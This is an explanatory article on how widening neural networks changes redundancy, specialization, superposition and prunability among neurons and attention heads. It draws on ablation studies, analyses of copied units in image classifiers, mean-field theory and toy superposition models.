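# How Model Width and Scale Change Redundancy and Specialization Among Internal Units

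## Units, width and what added capacity could do

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made of many small components. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between these components until the outputs are good. Nobody assigns the components their roles, so interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, tries to work out what each one does. An open question is what additional components do when a network is made larger. They might copy what others already do, respond to narrower things, or carry several unrelated things at once. The answer matters to engineers who want to shrink a large model and to researchers who remove components one at a time to see what breaks. It also affects whether an explanation worked out in a small model will hold in a large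 one.

### Neurons, channels and attention heads

A *unit* is any single internal component whose role researchers can study. The simplest is the neuron, which multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. With that function, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 has an activity of 2; if it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and its activity is 0. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the corresponding unit is the channel, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the image to map where a pattern occurs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in a different orientation.

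Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, to that vector (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). The MLP is a bank of ordinary neurons that process each token's vector separately. Each attention head picks out earlier tokens, reads information from their vectors and writes it into the current token's vector.

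Units can also work together as a circuit, a connected set that carries out an identifiable computation. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with two heads in a toy language model. The model processes the name "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and some words later it reaches "D" again. One head has stored the information that "urs" followed "D" the first time. The second head retrieves this information and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

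The residual stream is the running total of everything the layers add to a token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel between layers. Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel and their results add up, so a researcher can delete one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. An MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (entries in the vector). At that ratio, the first half of a 50-layer model has 100 neurons for every dimension, so the neurons cannot each have their own dimension.

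### Width, depth, parameters and data

Width is the number of units in a layer, depth is the number of layers, and parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in the whole network. "Scale" usually means parameter count, which depends on both width and depth. In published figures for transformers, "width" normally means the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The number of MLP neurons per layer tends to rise in proportion to this width, but the number of attention heads need not.

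The Pythia models show how much this can matter. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained language models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order. Four of these models appear below, with neuron totals that assume the usual four neurons per dimension.

| Parameters | Layers | Stream dimensions | Heads per layer | MLP neurons in total | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
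| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 98,304 | 384 |
| 1.0 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 131,072 | 128 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 327,680 | 1,024 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 524,288 | 1,024 |

From the first row to the second, the parameter count more than doubles, but the number of neurons grows by only a third and the number of heads falls by two-thirds. Someone who found less duplication among the larger model's heads might attribute it to scale, when that model simply has fewer heads to duplicate one another. The last two rows make a better comparison for width because depth and the number of heads stay fixed, though each head grows from 80 dimensions to 128 and the learning rate, the size of the steps in training, differs a little.

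Models with nearly equal parameter counts can also differ in loss (prediction error, where lower is better). *The Depth Delusion* (2026) compares two such models, each trained on 6.4 billion tokens. The one with 2 layers and a width of 1,024 has 128.7 million parameters and reached a loss of 3.542, while the one with 24 layers and a width of 512 has 127.4 million and reached 3.468. A third model, with 16 layers and a width of 512, has only 102.2 million parameters but reached a lower loss than either, 3.435.

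A cleaner design varies only width. In *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 32-layer language models of six widths, from 512 to 3,072, on the same data and with the same settings, and repeated each width from eight random starting points. They studied how reliably a direction of improvement found on training data carries over to new data, but the same design would suit questions about units. It still cannot separate the effects of width from those of parameter count, because doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the connections between them unless the designer removes some.

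A larger model may be further from the end of its learning than a smaller one trained on the same amount of data. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 730 per parameter for the 410-million-parameter model and 43 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this concern. It analyses "student" networks that learn to imitate a "teacher" network, where input size and network width grow in proportion. The number of training samples needed before single student neurons match single teacher neurons grows as a power of the width, and the power depends on the neurons' nonlinear function. If the power were 3, a network twice as wide would need eight times the data. A wide network might therefore have few specialized neurons because its training stopped too early.

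### Features and the units that carry them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". A monosemantic unit responds to one feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. For example, Olah and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Selectivity is the degree to which a unit's activity or output concentrates on one kind of content. A unit is specialized if it is dedicated to a narrow feature or domain, such as one programming language. If one neuron responds to all dogs and nothing else, and another responds only to terriers, both are monosemantic, but the second is more specialized.

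In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, where a direction is a pattern of activity across units. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can usually distinguish them, so the model saves neurons but occasionally confuses the two.

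Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features and two neurons. Suppose the first feature raises both neurons' activations equally, while the second raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two activation patterns, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. Two dimensions are enough to represent both features without superposition.

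*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) defines two further terms for units that a network could apparently do without. A unit is prunable if removing it does not significantly change the network's output, and redundant if a weighted sum of other units in the same layer reproduces its activity. A neuron whose activity always equals the sum of two others is redundant, but removing it can still change the output if the next layer uses it, while a neuron with outgoing weights of zero is prunable even if nothing else in the layer resembles it.

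Researchers measure what a unit contributes through ablation. They remove the unit or fix its activity at a neutral value, then measure what the network loses. Rai and colleagues warn that fixing the activity at zero may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. If so, the damage comes from the unfamiliar input and reveals little about the unit. If a neuron's activity always lies between 5 and 7, fixing it at 6 removes the information it carries but keeps its activity at the usual level. An average can also be unlike any real activity. For example, when a component's activities lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which no real input produces. Resampling avoids this problem by substituting the activity that another real input produced.

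### Four neurons widened to eight

Suppose a layer of an image classifier has four neurons, one each for dogs, wheels, grass and lettering. Each neuron has an activity of 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the next layer receives that number as the signal for the feature. If the layer is widened to eight neurons, training might use them in any of the three ways shown in the table.

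| Neuron | Before | (a) Copying | (b) Splitting | (c) Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dogs | dogs | terriers | dogs |
| 2 | wheels | wheels | car wheels | wheels |
| 3 | grass | grass | grass | grass |
| 4 | lettering | lettering | lettering | lettering |
| 5 | – | dogs | hounds | snow, boats, clocks |
| 6 | – | dogs | spaniels | snow, lamps, forks |
| 7 | – | dogs | other dogs | boats, lamps, bridges |
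| 8 | – | wheels | other wheels | clocks, forks, bridges |

In case (a) there are four dog neurons, and if the next layer gives each a weight of one quarter, the dog signal is still 1. Ablating one of them lowers the signal to 0.75 on every picture of a dog. Ablating one of the two wheel neurons halves the wheel signal. The grass neuron has no copy, so ablating it removes the grass signal entirely, as it would in the narrow layer. Half of the eight neurons are redundant in the sense that four would reproduce all the activity in the layer.

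The effect of removing a copy depends on the assumption that the weights are equal. Casper and colleagues prove that redundancy and prunability need not occur together by constructing networks twice as wide as the original that compute exactly the same output. Their method for making copies indispensable can be applied to the wheel neurons. If their weights are 5.5 and −4.5, the two still add up to a signal of 1, but removing the first leaves −4.5, a far worse error than losing the feature altogether. If the weights are 1 and 0 instead, the second copy can be removed without changing the output.

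Case (b) has no copies. Suppose the test set contains 100 pictures of dogs, 25 for each of the four dog neurons. Ablating the terrier neuron destroys the dog signal on 25 pictures and leaves the other 75 unchanged. The average loss is a quarter, the same as when one of the four equal copies in case (a) is ablated, but in (a) every picture loses a quarter of its signal. Copying and splitting can therefore be distinguished by the losses on individual pictures, but not by the average. If the original general dog neuron remained alongside the four narrower ones, its activity would be their sum, so it would be redundant even though no two neurons in the layer were alike.

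In case (c) the old neurons keep their features and the four new ones represent six more, each on a different pair of neurons. The layer now has ten features in eight neurons, so it uses superposition, and every new neuron is polysemantic. The next layer detects snow by averaging neurons 5 and 6. When snow is the only new feature in the picture, this average is 1, but the reading for boats, which shares neuron 5, is 0.5. The next layer can remove such false signals by ignoring readings of 0.5 or less. Ablating neuron 5 then lowers the snow reading from 1 to 0.5, so the network can no longer detect snow, and it loses boats and clocks for the same reason. It can still detect lamps, forks and bridges. Ablating neuron 1 removes only dogs. The new features must rarely occur together for this to work, because a picture with both snow and bridges activates all four new neurons, and the readings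 for lamps, forks, boats and clocks are then also 1.

### Why the outcomes occur together

A real layer can fit more than one column of the table, since training might duplicate one feature, split another and mix a dozen more. Even a single unit can have more than one label, such as a terrier neuron with an exact copy, which is both specialized and redundant.

Widening a network may also increase both specialization and mixing. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) picture features as competing for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features each get a neuron more or less to themselves, less useful ones share, and the rest go unrepresented. On this account, when the network widens, some features that used to share get their own neurons, while features that were missing begin to share. Further widening can also lead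 to copying. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* that extra neurons in the last hidden layer of image classifiers first learn new features and then, past a critical width, repeat existing ones.

This is why the number of specialized units and their share should be considered separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 neurons in a small network are each dedicated to a single feature, compared with 400 of 10,000 in a larger one. The count has quadrupled, but the share has dropped from 10% to 4%. The larger network has more specialized neurons, even though a typical neuron in it is less likely to be specialized.

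Dravid and colleagues studied neurons that recur in independently trained models and tend to be selective. The number of these neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because that power is below 1, their count grew while their share shrank. The language models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, a factor of 300, but only from about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. At a power of 0.6, fifty times as many neurons gives about ten times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to about a fifth. The decline would look steeper relative to parameters, so any comparison has to state which total it uses. Even in a single modest layer, only a small share of neurons may specialize. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes a network of 512 neurons in which only 9 came to correlate strongly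 with the function the network was learning.

### What a weak ablation effect can mean

A unit whose removal changes little may have a spare copy elsewhere in the network, or it may be unused. Casper and colleagues note that a unit can be prunable because it rarely becomes active, because its outgoing weights are small, or because later layers discard its output. In each case, the unit can be removed even if no other unit carries the same information.

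Later components may also change in a way that offsets part of the damage from ablating an earlier one. This self-repair makes the earlier component look less important than it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components need not switch on in response to the ablation, because they were already opposing the earlier one. For example, if a unit adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer and a later unit reacts to it by subtracting 1, ablating the first unit removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2.

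The effect of removing one unit can depend on which others are already gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this dependence to find backup components. In case (a), suppose the classifier answers "dog" whenever the signal from the four identical dog neurons exceeds 0.4. Removing one neuron leaves a signal of 0.75 and removing a second leaves 0.5, so the answer stays the same. Removing a third leaves 0.25, and the answer changes. The third neuron therefore looks essential when the neurons are removed in sequence, even though it is identical to the others and all four look dispensable when tested individually.

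Finally, the test data may contain nothing that activates the unit. If the test set has no terriers, ablating the terrier neuron of case (b) has no effect. This problem probably gets worse as units specialize, since a neuron for a rare programming language can only be tested on data that includes the language. Finding no effect on general text is therefore weak evidence about such a neuron. A researcher can search a larger collection for the inputs that activate the neuron most and repeat the ablation on those. A better test of redundancy than ablation is to try to reconstruct the unit's activity from the rest of its layer.

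## Widened image classifiers: removable, redundant and copied units

Wider image classifiers usually recognize new images at least as well as narrower ones, even when they have far more adjustable weights than training examples. This puzzled researchers in the 2010s, because such a model could fit chance details of its training set and do worse on new images. One possible explanation is that a wide network leaves part of its capacity unused, or uses it to repeat what a narrower network does once. Casper and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 by counting the units that a network could do without. Two years later, Doimo and colleagues looked for whole copies of what a layer represents. Their networks are small by today's standards, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on the same questions.

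### Counting prunable and redundant units

Casper and colleagues trained standard classifiers at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their normal width. They used ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, whose small images fall into ten categories. They could not train the two widest Inception networks on their hardware, so they added a version in which they varied the width of only one layer over the full range.

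To count prunable units, they ablated growing proportions of randomly chosen units and recorded how many test images kept the intact network's label. The count is the number of units they could remove before 20% of the labels changed. This is stricter than a test of accuracy because it also counts changes from one wrong label to another.

To count redundant units, they applied principal component analysis to the activity of each layer. It finds the fewest weighted sums of units that can reproduce the layer's activity while leaving at most 5% of the variance unexplained. If a layer has 256 units and 60 such sums are enough, 196 units count as redundant. Looser limits, up to 50% changed labels and 15% unexplained variance, gave similar trends.

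The main statistic is the gain, *g*, the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. Since the total number of units also doubles, a gain of 2 means the prunable or redundant share stays the same. Casper and colleagues show that untrained networks with random weights should have a gain of 2 on both measures, so a higher gain must come from training. The table gives the lowest and highest gains in each group of experiments.

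| Networks | Gain in prunable units | Gain in redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 3.15–3.86 | 1.79–2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, with true or random labels | 1.97–2.69 | 2.21–2.59 |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with different regularizers | 2.70–2.93 | 2.17–2.39 |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with different starting weights | 2.29–2.81 | 2.25–2.42 |
| Small networks on synthetic data | 2.03–2.14 | 2.08–2.45 |

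The gain fell below 2 only for redundancy in Inception-v3 and for prunability in ResNet56 with random labels. In every other case, the wider networks had a larger share of redundant or prunable units.

These gains compound. Over the four doublings from a quarter to four times normal width, a gain of 3.15 per doubling multiplies the number of prunable units by about 98, while the total number of units grows by a factor of 16. The prunable share therefore grows about sixfold, so at most 16% of the narrowest network's units could have been prunable. If 80% had been prunable at that width, the gain could not exceed about 2.11 per doubling, even if every unit in the widest network were prunable. A gain near 2 is therefore compatible with high redundancy.

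The numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant units also rose with width in every network, though they less than doubled each time the width doubled. Suppose 10 of a layer's 100 units are redundant. With a gain of 2.2, doubling the width produces 22 redundant units out of 200, so the layer gains 12 redundant units and 88 non-redundant ones. The number of redundant units grows faster than the layer, but most of the added units still contribute something the others cannot reproduce.

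Later theory supports the finding on prunability. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that wide trained networks contain much smaller subnetworks that perform nearly as well without retraining, whatever the data. In their simulations, removing a fixed proportion of the network caused less error as width grew. But their algorithm chooses what to remove by estimating the effect on the loss, so the proof guarantees only that a good selection exists. Random ablation is a harder test because it requires most selections to be good.

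### How wide networks can compute the same function

To show that redundancy and prunability can occur separately, Casper and colleagues double a network's last hidden layer in three ways. Let *u* be the activities in the original layer and θ the weights connecting it to the output, so the output is θ*u*. In the table, *v* is a set of new activities that are uncorrelated with *u* and with one another, and *b* is a large constant.

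| Activities in the doubled layer | Outgoing weights | More prunable units? | More redundant units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* and *u* | θ and 0 | yes | yes |
| *u* and *v* | θ and 0 | yes | no |
| *u* and *u* | ½(θ + *b*) and ½(θ − *b*) | no | yes |

The output is θ*u* in all three cases. The last case gives the weights of 5.5 and −4.5 for the earlier wheel neurons, with θ = 1 and *b* = 10. Removing the second copy of a unit changes the output by ½(*b* − θ)*u*, which can be made arbitrarily large by increasing *b*. The same steps can then double the earlier layers.

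*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives the exact conditions for widening a network in this way. When neurons in two consecutive layers are copied, the weights from all copies of a neuron in the first layer to each copy of a neuron in the second must add up to the original weight between those two neurons. The total can be divided among the copies in any way, even with some negative weights. One narrow network therefore corresponds to infinitely many wide ones that compute the same function but respond very differently to ablation.

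A wide network can also match a narrow one without having any spare units. Casper and colleagues imagine inputs made of ones and zeros, in which the first digit is 1 if the remaining digits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The task is to report the first digit. One network could do this with a single unit that reads that digit. If there are ten remaining digits, a second network could use 1,024 units, each detecting one possible pattern of those digits, and compute the answer from them. Both networks are always right, but no unit in the second can be rebuilt from the others. The growth in prunable and redundant units is therefore a result of training, not a necessary consequence of a wide network doing the same job as a narrow one.

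### Starting weights, random labels and regularization

The variance of the random initial weights affected which kind of unit became more common in wider AlexNets. With the lower-variance Glorot initialization, wider networks became much more tolerant of random ablation, while correlations between units in the last convolutional layer rose only slightly. With the higher-variance He initialization, tolerance improved much less and the correlations rose much more. Both sets of networks kept their accuracy when widened, so an ablation test alone would have missed much of the spare capacity in the He networks.

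In small networks trained on inputs with 10,000 dimensions, Casper and colleagues found the most redundancy with the smallest starting weights, so larger starting weights do not always lead to more redundancy.

Casper and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing. Networks of normal width or wider fitted at least 99% of these labels, and the number of redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width. They interpret the growth in redundant units as implicit regularization, a tendency of training itself to favour simple solutions. Because this growth can occur even when there is no general rule to learn, it cannot by itself explain why wide networks do well on new images.

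Explicit regularization, which engineers add to discourage overfitting, had only modest effects on the trends. The experiments tested data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), dropout (switching off random units during training), weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights) and all three together. Changing the batch size or learning rate made no visible difference. Widening a single layer of Inception-v3 raised the counts in that layer and left those in other layers unchanged.

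### Images that activate narrow and wide networks

A wide network's units might be harder to interpret if many of them are idle or duplicated. To test this, Casper and colleagues used software to adjust an image until it activated a chosen unit as strongly as possible. They compared ResNet18 at a quarter and four times normal width, and Inception-v3 at a quarter and normal width, using eight random units per network at each depth. As a proxy for interpretability, they used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, on the assumption that smoother images are easier to interpret.

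Width had no consistent effect on how smooth the images were. Across 16 depths in the two designs, the narrow network had significantly smoother images at five and the wide network at two, with no clear difference at the other nine. In the final block of ResNet18, the narrow network's images had about 12% less total variation. Its images were also smoother in the last three Inception stages, but that difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared the images' frequency patterns instead of their pixels. The test was rough because it covered few units and included no human judgements of what they represent.

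### Copies in the last hidden layer

Doimo and colleagues focused on the last hidden layer, whose activities the network uses directly to choose a label. They trained networks of increasing width on three tasks: deciding whether a handwritten digit from MNIST is odd or even, and classifying the images in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. In the last hidden layer of the widest network, they kept a random group of neurons, which they call a chunk, and set the rest to zero without retraining. They repeated the test with 500 random chunks of each size.

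Small chunks did badly, but chunks above a critical size performed about as well as a complete network whose last layer had that many neurons. For example, 128 neurons picked at random from a 512-neuron layer did roughly as well on CIFAR-10 as a separately trained network with 128. Chunks above the critical size also classified almost all the training images correctly. Doimo and colleagues call such a chunk a clone, because it contains nearly everything the full layer represents. Dividing the layer's width by the critical size gives the number of separate copies the layer can hold.

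| Task | Width of last layer | Neurons needed for a copy | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

A copy here is a group of neurons that can all differ from one another, and none needs an exact duplicate elsewhere. The groups have no fixed membership, since almost any sufficiently large random selection of neurons can serve as a copy.

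The rate at which errors fell is further evidence of copying. Very wide networks approach a minimum error, which the researchers estimated by averaging the predictions of 20 networks. Above the critical size, the excess over this minimum shrank in proportion to the chunk's width to the power −1/2. For example, if 100 neurons had an excess error of 2 percentage points, 400 would have 1. Averaging independent measurements reduces random error at the same rate, so this is the rate we would expect if each copy gave a separate, slightly noisy reading of the same features.

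The exponent alone is weak evidence, because many kinds of averaging could produce it. Doimo and colleagues therefore also predicted the activity of each neuron in the full layer as a weighted sum of the activities in a chunk. For chunks above the critical size, these predictions explained nearly all the variance, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons, as independent noise would be. Smaller chunks gave larger, correlated errors, which suggests that they were missing whole features.

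Copies formed late in training. A Wide-ResNet with 512 neurons in its last layer reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 after about 160 passes through the data. Over the next 20 passes, chunks of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and the full network's error on new images fell slightly further. After that, both stopped improving.

These results required both training until the training error reached zero and weight decay. Without weight decay, the same Wide-ResNet showed neither the −1/2 pattern nor the uncorrelated reconstruction errors. On ImageNet, even a ResNet50 with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, four times the usual number, misclassified about 8% of the training images. It had no copies, and a chunk of 4,096 neurons could not reconstruct the full layer.

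The copying is visible in one layer but depends on the capacity of the whole network. Doimo and colleagues found that widening only the last layer of a narrow network hardly changed performance on CIFAR-10. When they instead kept the last layer at 128 neurons and widened the earlier layers, 16 random neurons became enough to classify nearly all the training images.

### Random subsets of pretrained neurons

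A layer that is highly redundant for an easy task can have little redundancy for a harder one. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) selected random neurons from the last hidden layer of networks trained on ImageNet, then trained a new linear classifier on those neurons for a different task. With 20% of the neurons in that layer of a ResNet50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's. They call this diffused redundancy because almost any random selection works.

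The number of neurons they could discard varied greatly between tasks. While keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy, they could drop 90% of the ResNet50 neurons for CIFAR-10, but only 50% for CIFAR-100 and 20% for a set of 102 kinds of flower. This helps to reconcile their finding with the absence of copies in the ImageNet networks of Doimo and colleagues, because distinguishing ten categories takes much less information than distinguishing 1,000. Their test was also easier, since they trained a new classifier for each selection of neurons.

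Nanda and colleagues found that more than about 20% of the neurons, chosen at random, did nearly as well as the same number of principal components, the weighted sums that capture the most variance. When they retrained the ResNet50 with fewer than the original 2,048 neurons in its last layer, the redundancy gradually decreased as the layer shrank. With only eight neurons, a classifier needed about 90% of them to match the full layer.

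Dropping neurons reduced accuracy much more in a few categories than in the rest, so the average overstated how well the remaining neurons could replace the full set. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the effect of removing dimensions also varies by task in models that convert text to vectors. Some of these vectors still worked well for classification after researchers kept only the first several dimensions, but their performance at retrieving relevant texts declined steadily as dimensions were removed.

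*Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) introduces a network whose neurons change over a series of internal steps. When versions of different widths were trained on CIFAR-100, the wider ones had neurons that were less similar to one another. Accuracy rose with width up to a point and then fell. The wider models could still have had more redundant neurons, because the paper compared neurons in pairs, and a neuron can be redundant without resembling any single other neuron.

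### Why weight decay mattered in only one study

Casper and colleagues found that weight decay made little difference to redundancy, while Doimo and colleagues found no copied units in networks trained without it. Much of this apparent conflict comes from what they measured. The gain describes how fast redundancy grows with width, so it would not change if weight decay raised redundancy by the same proportion at every width.

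The two definitions also set different standards. If 60 weighted sums explain 95% of the variance in a layer of 512 neurons, then 452 of the neurons are redundant by the first definition. But the remaining 5% of the variance might include the small differences that separate cats from dogs, and a random chunk of 100 neurons might miss them. The layer would then contain no copies, even though it is highly redundant.

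Training time may also have contributed. Casper and colleagues stopped training their AlexNets when performance on a separate set of images peaked. Doimo and colleagues saw copies form around and after the point of zero training error, which the AlexNets may not have reached.

Experiments without weight decay show that networks can have redundancy that removing units does not reveal. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained student networks of different widths to imitate a fixed teacher. They counted how many directions in weight space they needed to recover the student's performance. Each direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron brought 21 parameters and required about 10.8 more directions. Once the student was wider, each added neuron required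 only about 1.7 more.

Pruning did not detect this change. Matveev and colleagues tried removing small weights, weights with little estimated effect, and whole neurons. With all three methods, the number of parameters they had to keep continued to rise after the student became wider than the teacher. Recalculating the output weights after pruning closed much of the gap. This would be expected if many neurons were redundant but not prunable, because the remaining neurons could replace them only with new outgoing weights.

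On the ordinary MNIST task of recognizing digits, the number of directions kept growing roughly in proportion to the parameter count. The added neurons apparently still affected the network's behaviour, even though wider networks were hardly more accurate. Doimo and colleagues found about ten copies in a network trained with weight decay to classify MNIST digits as odd or even. That task is simpler than recognizing digits, so weight decay may not account for the whole difference between the two results.

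Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* how weight decay could produce copying through condensation, in which the incoming weights of many neurons come to point in the same direction. With the usual nonlinear function, such neurons respond to the same inputs in fixed proportion and can act as a single neuron. This is copying in a stricter sense than with the chunks, because here individual neurons are duplicated.

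The main example has 200 neurons, large starting weights and only four training points. The network fitted the points by step 447, but its neurons still pointed in many directions. Weight decay then kept shrinking the neurons, which left a small error in the network's output. As the neurons shrank, this error had a stronger effect on their directions. By about step 16,000 the neurons had nearly stopped shrinking, but they kept turning towards the directions that would best reduce the error. By step 80,000 they had gathered into two tight groups, and the network closely matched the two-part function that had generated the data.

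With large starting weights and no weight decay, a sufficiently wide network of this kind would stay near its starting directions. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) reports that with small starting weights, neurons condense even without weight decay. They tend to form a few groups early in training and split into more groups as the network learns finer details. Whether copying requires regularization may therefore depend on the size of the starting weights. Condensation might also explain why Casper and colleagues saw the most redundancy with small starting weights in some of their simplest networks, though it does not explain the opposite pattern in AlexNet.

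The detailed theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and a single input number, but there are signs of condensation in larger networks. Xu, Zhang and Zhou examined a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and found groups of similar channels in its last convolutional layer, but much less grouping in the first. This is compatible with the absence of clones on ImageNet, because groups of similar channels are not complete copies of the layer.

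### Neurons in infinitely wide networks

Mathematicians can often describe a network more simply by letting its width grow without limit. The neurons' behavior in this limit depends on how the size of their contributions changes with width. Suppose a network computes its output by adding the contributions of *m* neurons and dividing the sum by a scaling factor, and each contribution starts as a random number around 1 or −1.

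If the scaling factor is the square root of *m*, tiny changes are enough for learning. With 10,000 neurons, the factor is 100, so shifting every contribution by 0.01 in the same direction changes the sum by 100 and the output by 1. The wider the network, the less each neuron has to change, and in the limit it keeps essentially the role it had by chance at the start. The network learns by combining these nearly fixed responses. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) contrasts this with the feature-learning regime, in which neurons adapt to the structure of the data.

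If the scaling factor is *m* itself, the same shift of 0.01 changes the output by only 0.01. In this case, called the mean-field limit, neurons must change substantially for the network to learn, however many there are. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019) derives the limit for networks with several layers and concludes that, with enough neurons, a network's behaviour no longer depends on how many it has. *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2020) develops the theory more rigorously and proves that it simplifies further when the starting weights are drawn independently from the same distributions.

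Mean-field theory predicts that the neurons in a layer behave like independent samples from one distribution, so widening the layer means taking more samples. Suppose one neuron in 1,000 detects a certain rare pattern. A layer of 100 neurons will lack such a detector about 90% of the time, while a layer of 10,000 will have about ten. The wider layer has more near-copies of common types and is more likely to include rare ones, though the proportions of the types stay the same.

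Starting weights that are even smaller lead to condensation. Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe a map of these outcomes for networks with one hidden layer, with the mean-field case at the boundary. On one side, the change in the neurons' incoming weights, relative to their starting size, shrinks to zero as width grows. On the other side, this relative change grows without limit, and the neurons condense into groups.

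In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested how closely real networks follow the mean-field theory. They trained networks of different widths with a scaling that preserves feature learning. If the theory holds, sufficiently wide networks should have matching losses, predictions and distributions of neuron activity. On an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, networks with 128 channels per layer already came close to this throughout training. Networks trained on ImageNet needed about 512 channels, and transformers trained on Wikipedia text a width of around 4,000.

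These widths are normal for practical models, but the agreement did not last on the harder tasks. Narrow networks fell behind wider ones as training went on, so the width needed to match the theory increased with training time. The distribution of activity across neurons remained similar at different widths, which supports the idea that neurons are samples from a common source but does not show that any particular neuron has a copy.

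The results of Casper and colleagues fit neither limit exactly. If neurons had barely changed from their random starting roles, the gains should have stayed near 2, as in untrained networks. The number of non-redundant units kept rising up to the largest widths tested, whereas in the mean-field limit it should have levelled off, because further samples from the same distribution would add almost nothing new.

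Vyas and colleagues tested more directly whether added neurons only repeat what others do. If they did, averaging the predictions of many narrow networks should work as well as training one wide network, since both would reduce the same random noise. Averaging helped, but a single wide network still outperformed the averaged narrow ones. The gap was larger on ImageNet and language modelling than on the simpler image task, so on hard tasks the extra width must have let the networks learn things the narrow ones missed.

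## Toy models: how width changes the packing of features

Nobody has a complete list of the features that an image classifier could learn, so it is hard to tell what extra width has added. Toy models avoid this problem because researchers generate the data and know every feature in it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network that has to store more features than it has hidden dimensions. Width here means the number of dimensions in the hidden vector, which corresponds to the width of a transformer's residual stream.

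### An autoencoder with too few dimensions

The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance *I*, which sets how much errors on that feature count.

The network gives each feature *i* a direction *W*ᵢ in a space of only *m* dimensions. The hidden vector *h* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction, adds a bias *b*ᵢ, and applies a ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero:

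*x*′ᵢ = ReLU(*W*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

Training minimizes the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs.

Two effects compete during this training. Suppose only feature *i* is active, at strength 1, and all biases are zero. The reading for feature *i* is then the squared length of *W*ᵢ, so the network does better as that length approaches 1. Elhage and colleagues call this improvement the feature benefit. The reading for any other feature *j* is the overlap *W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ, which should be zero, and the error it causes is called interference.

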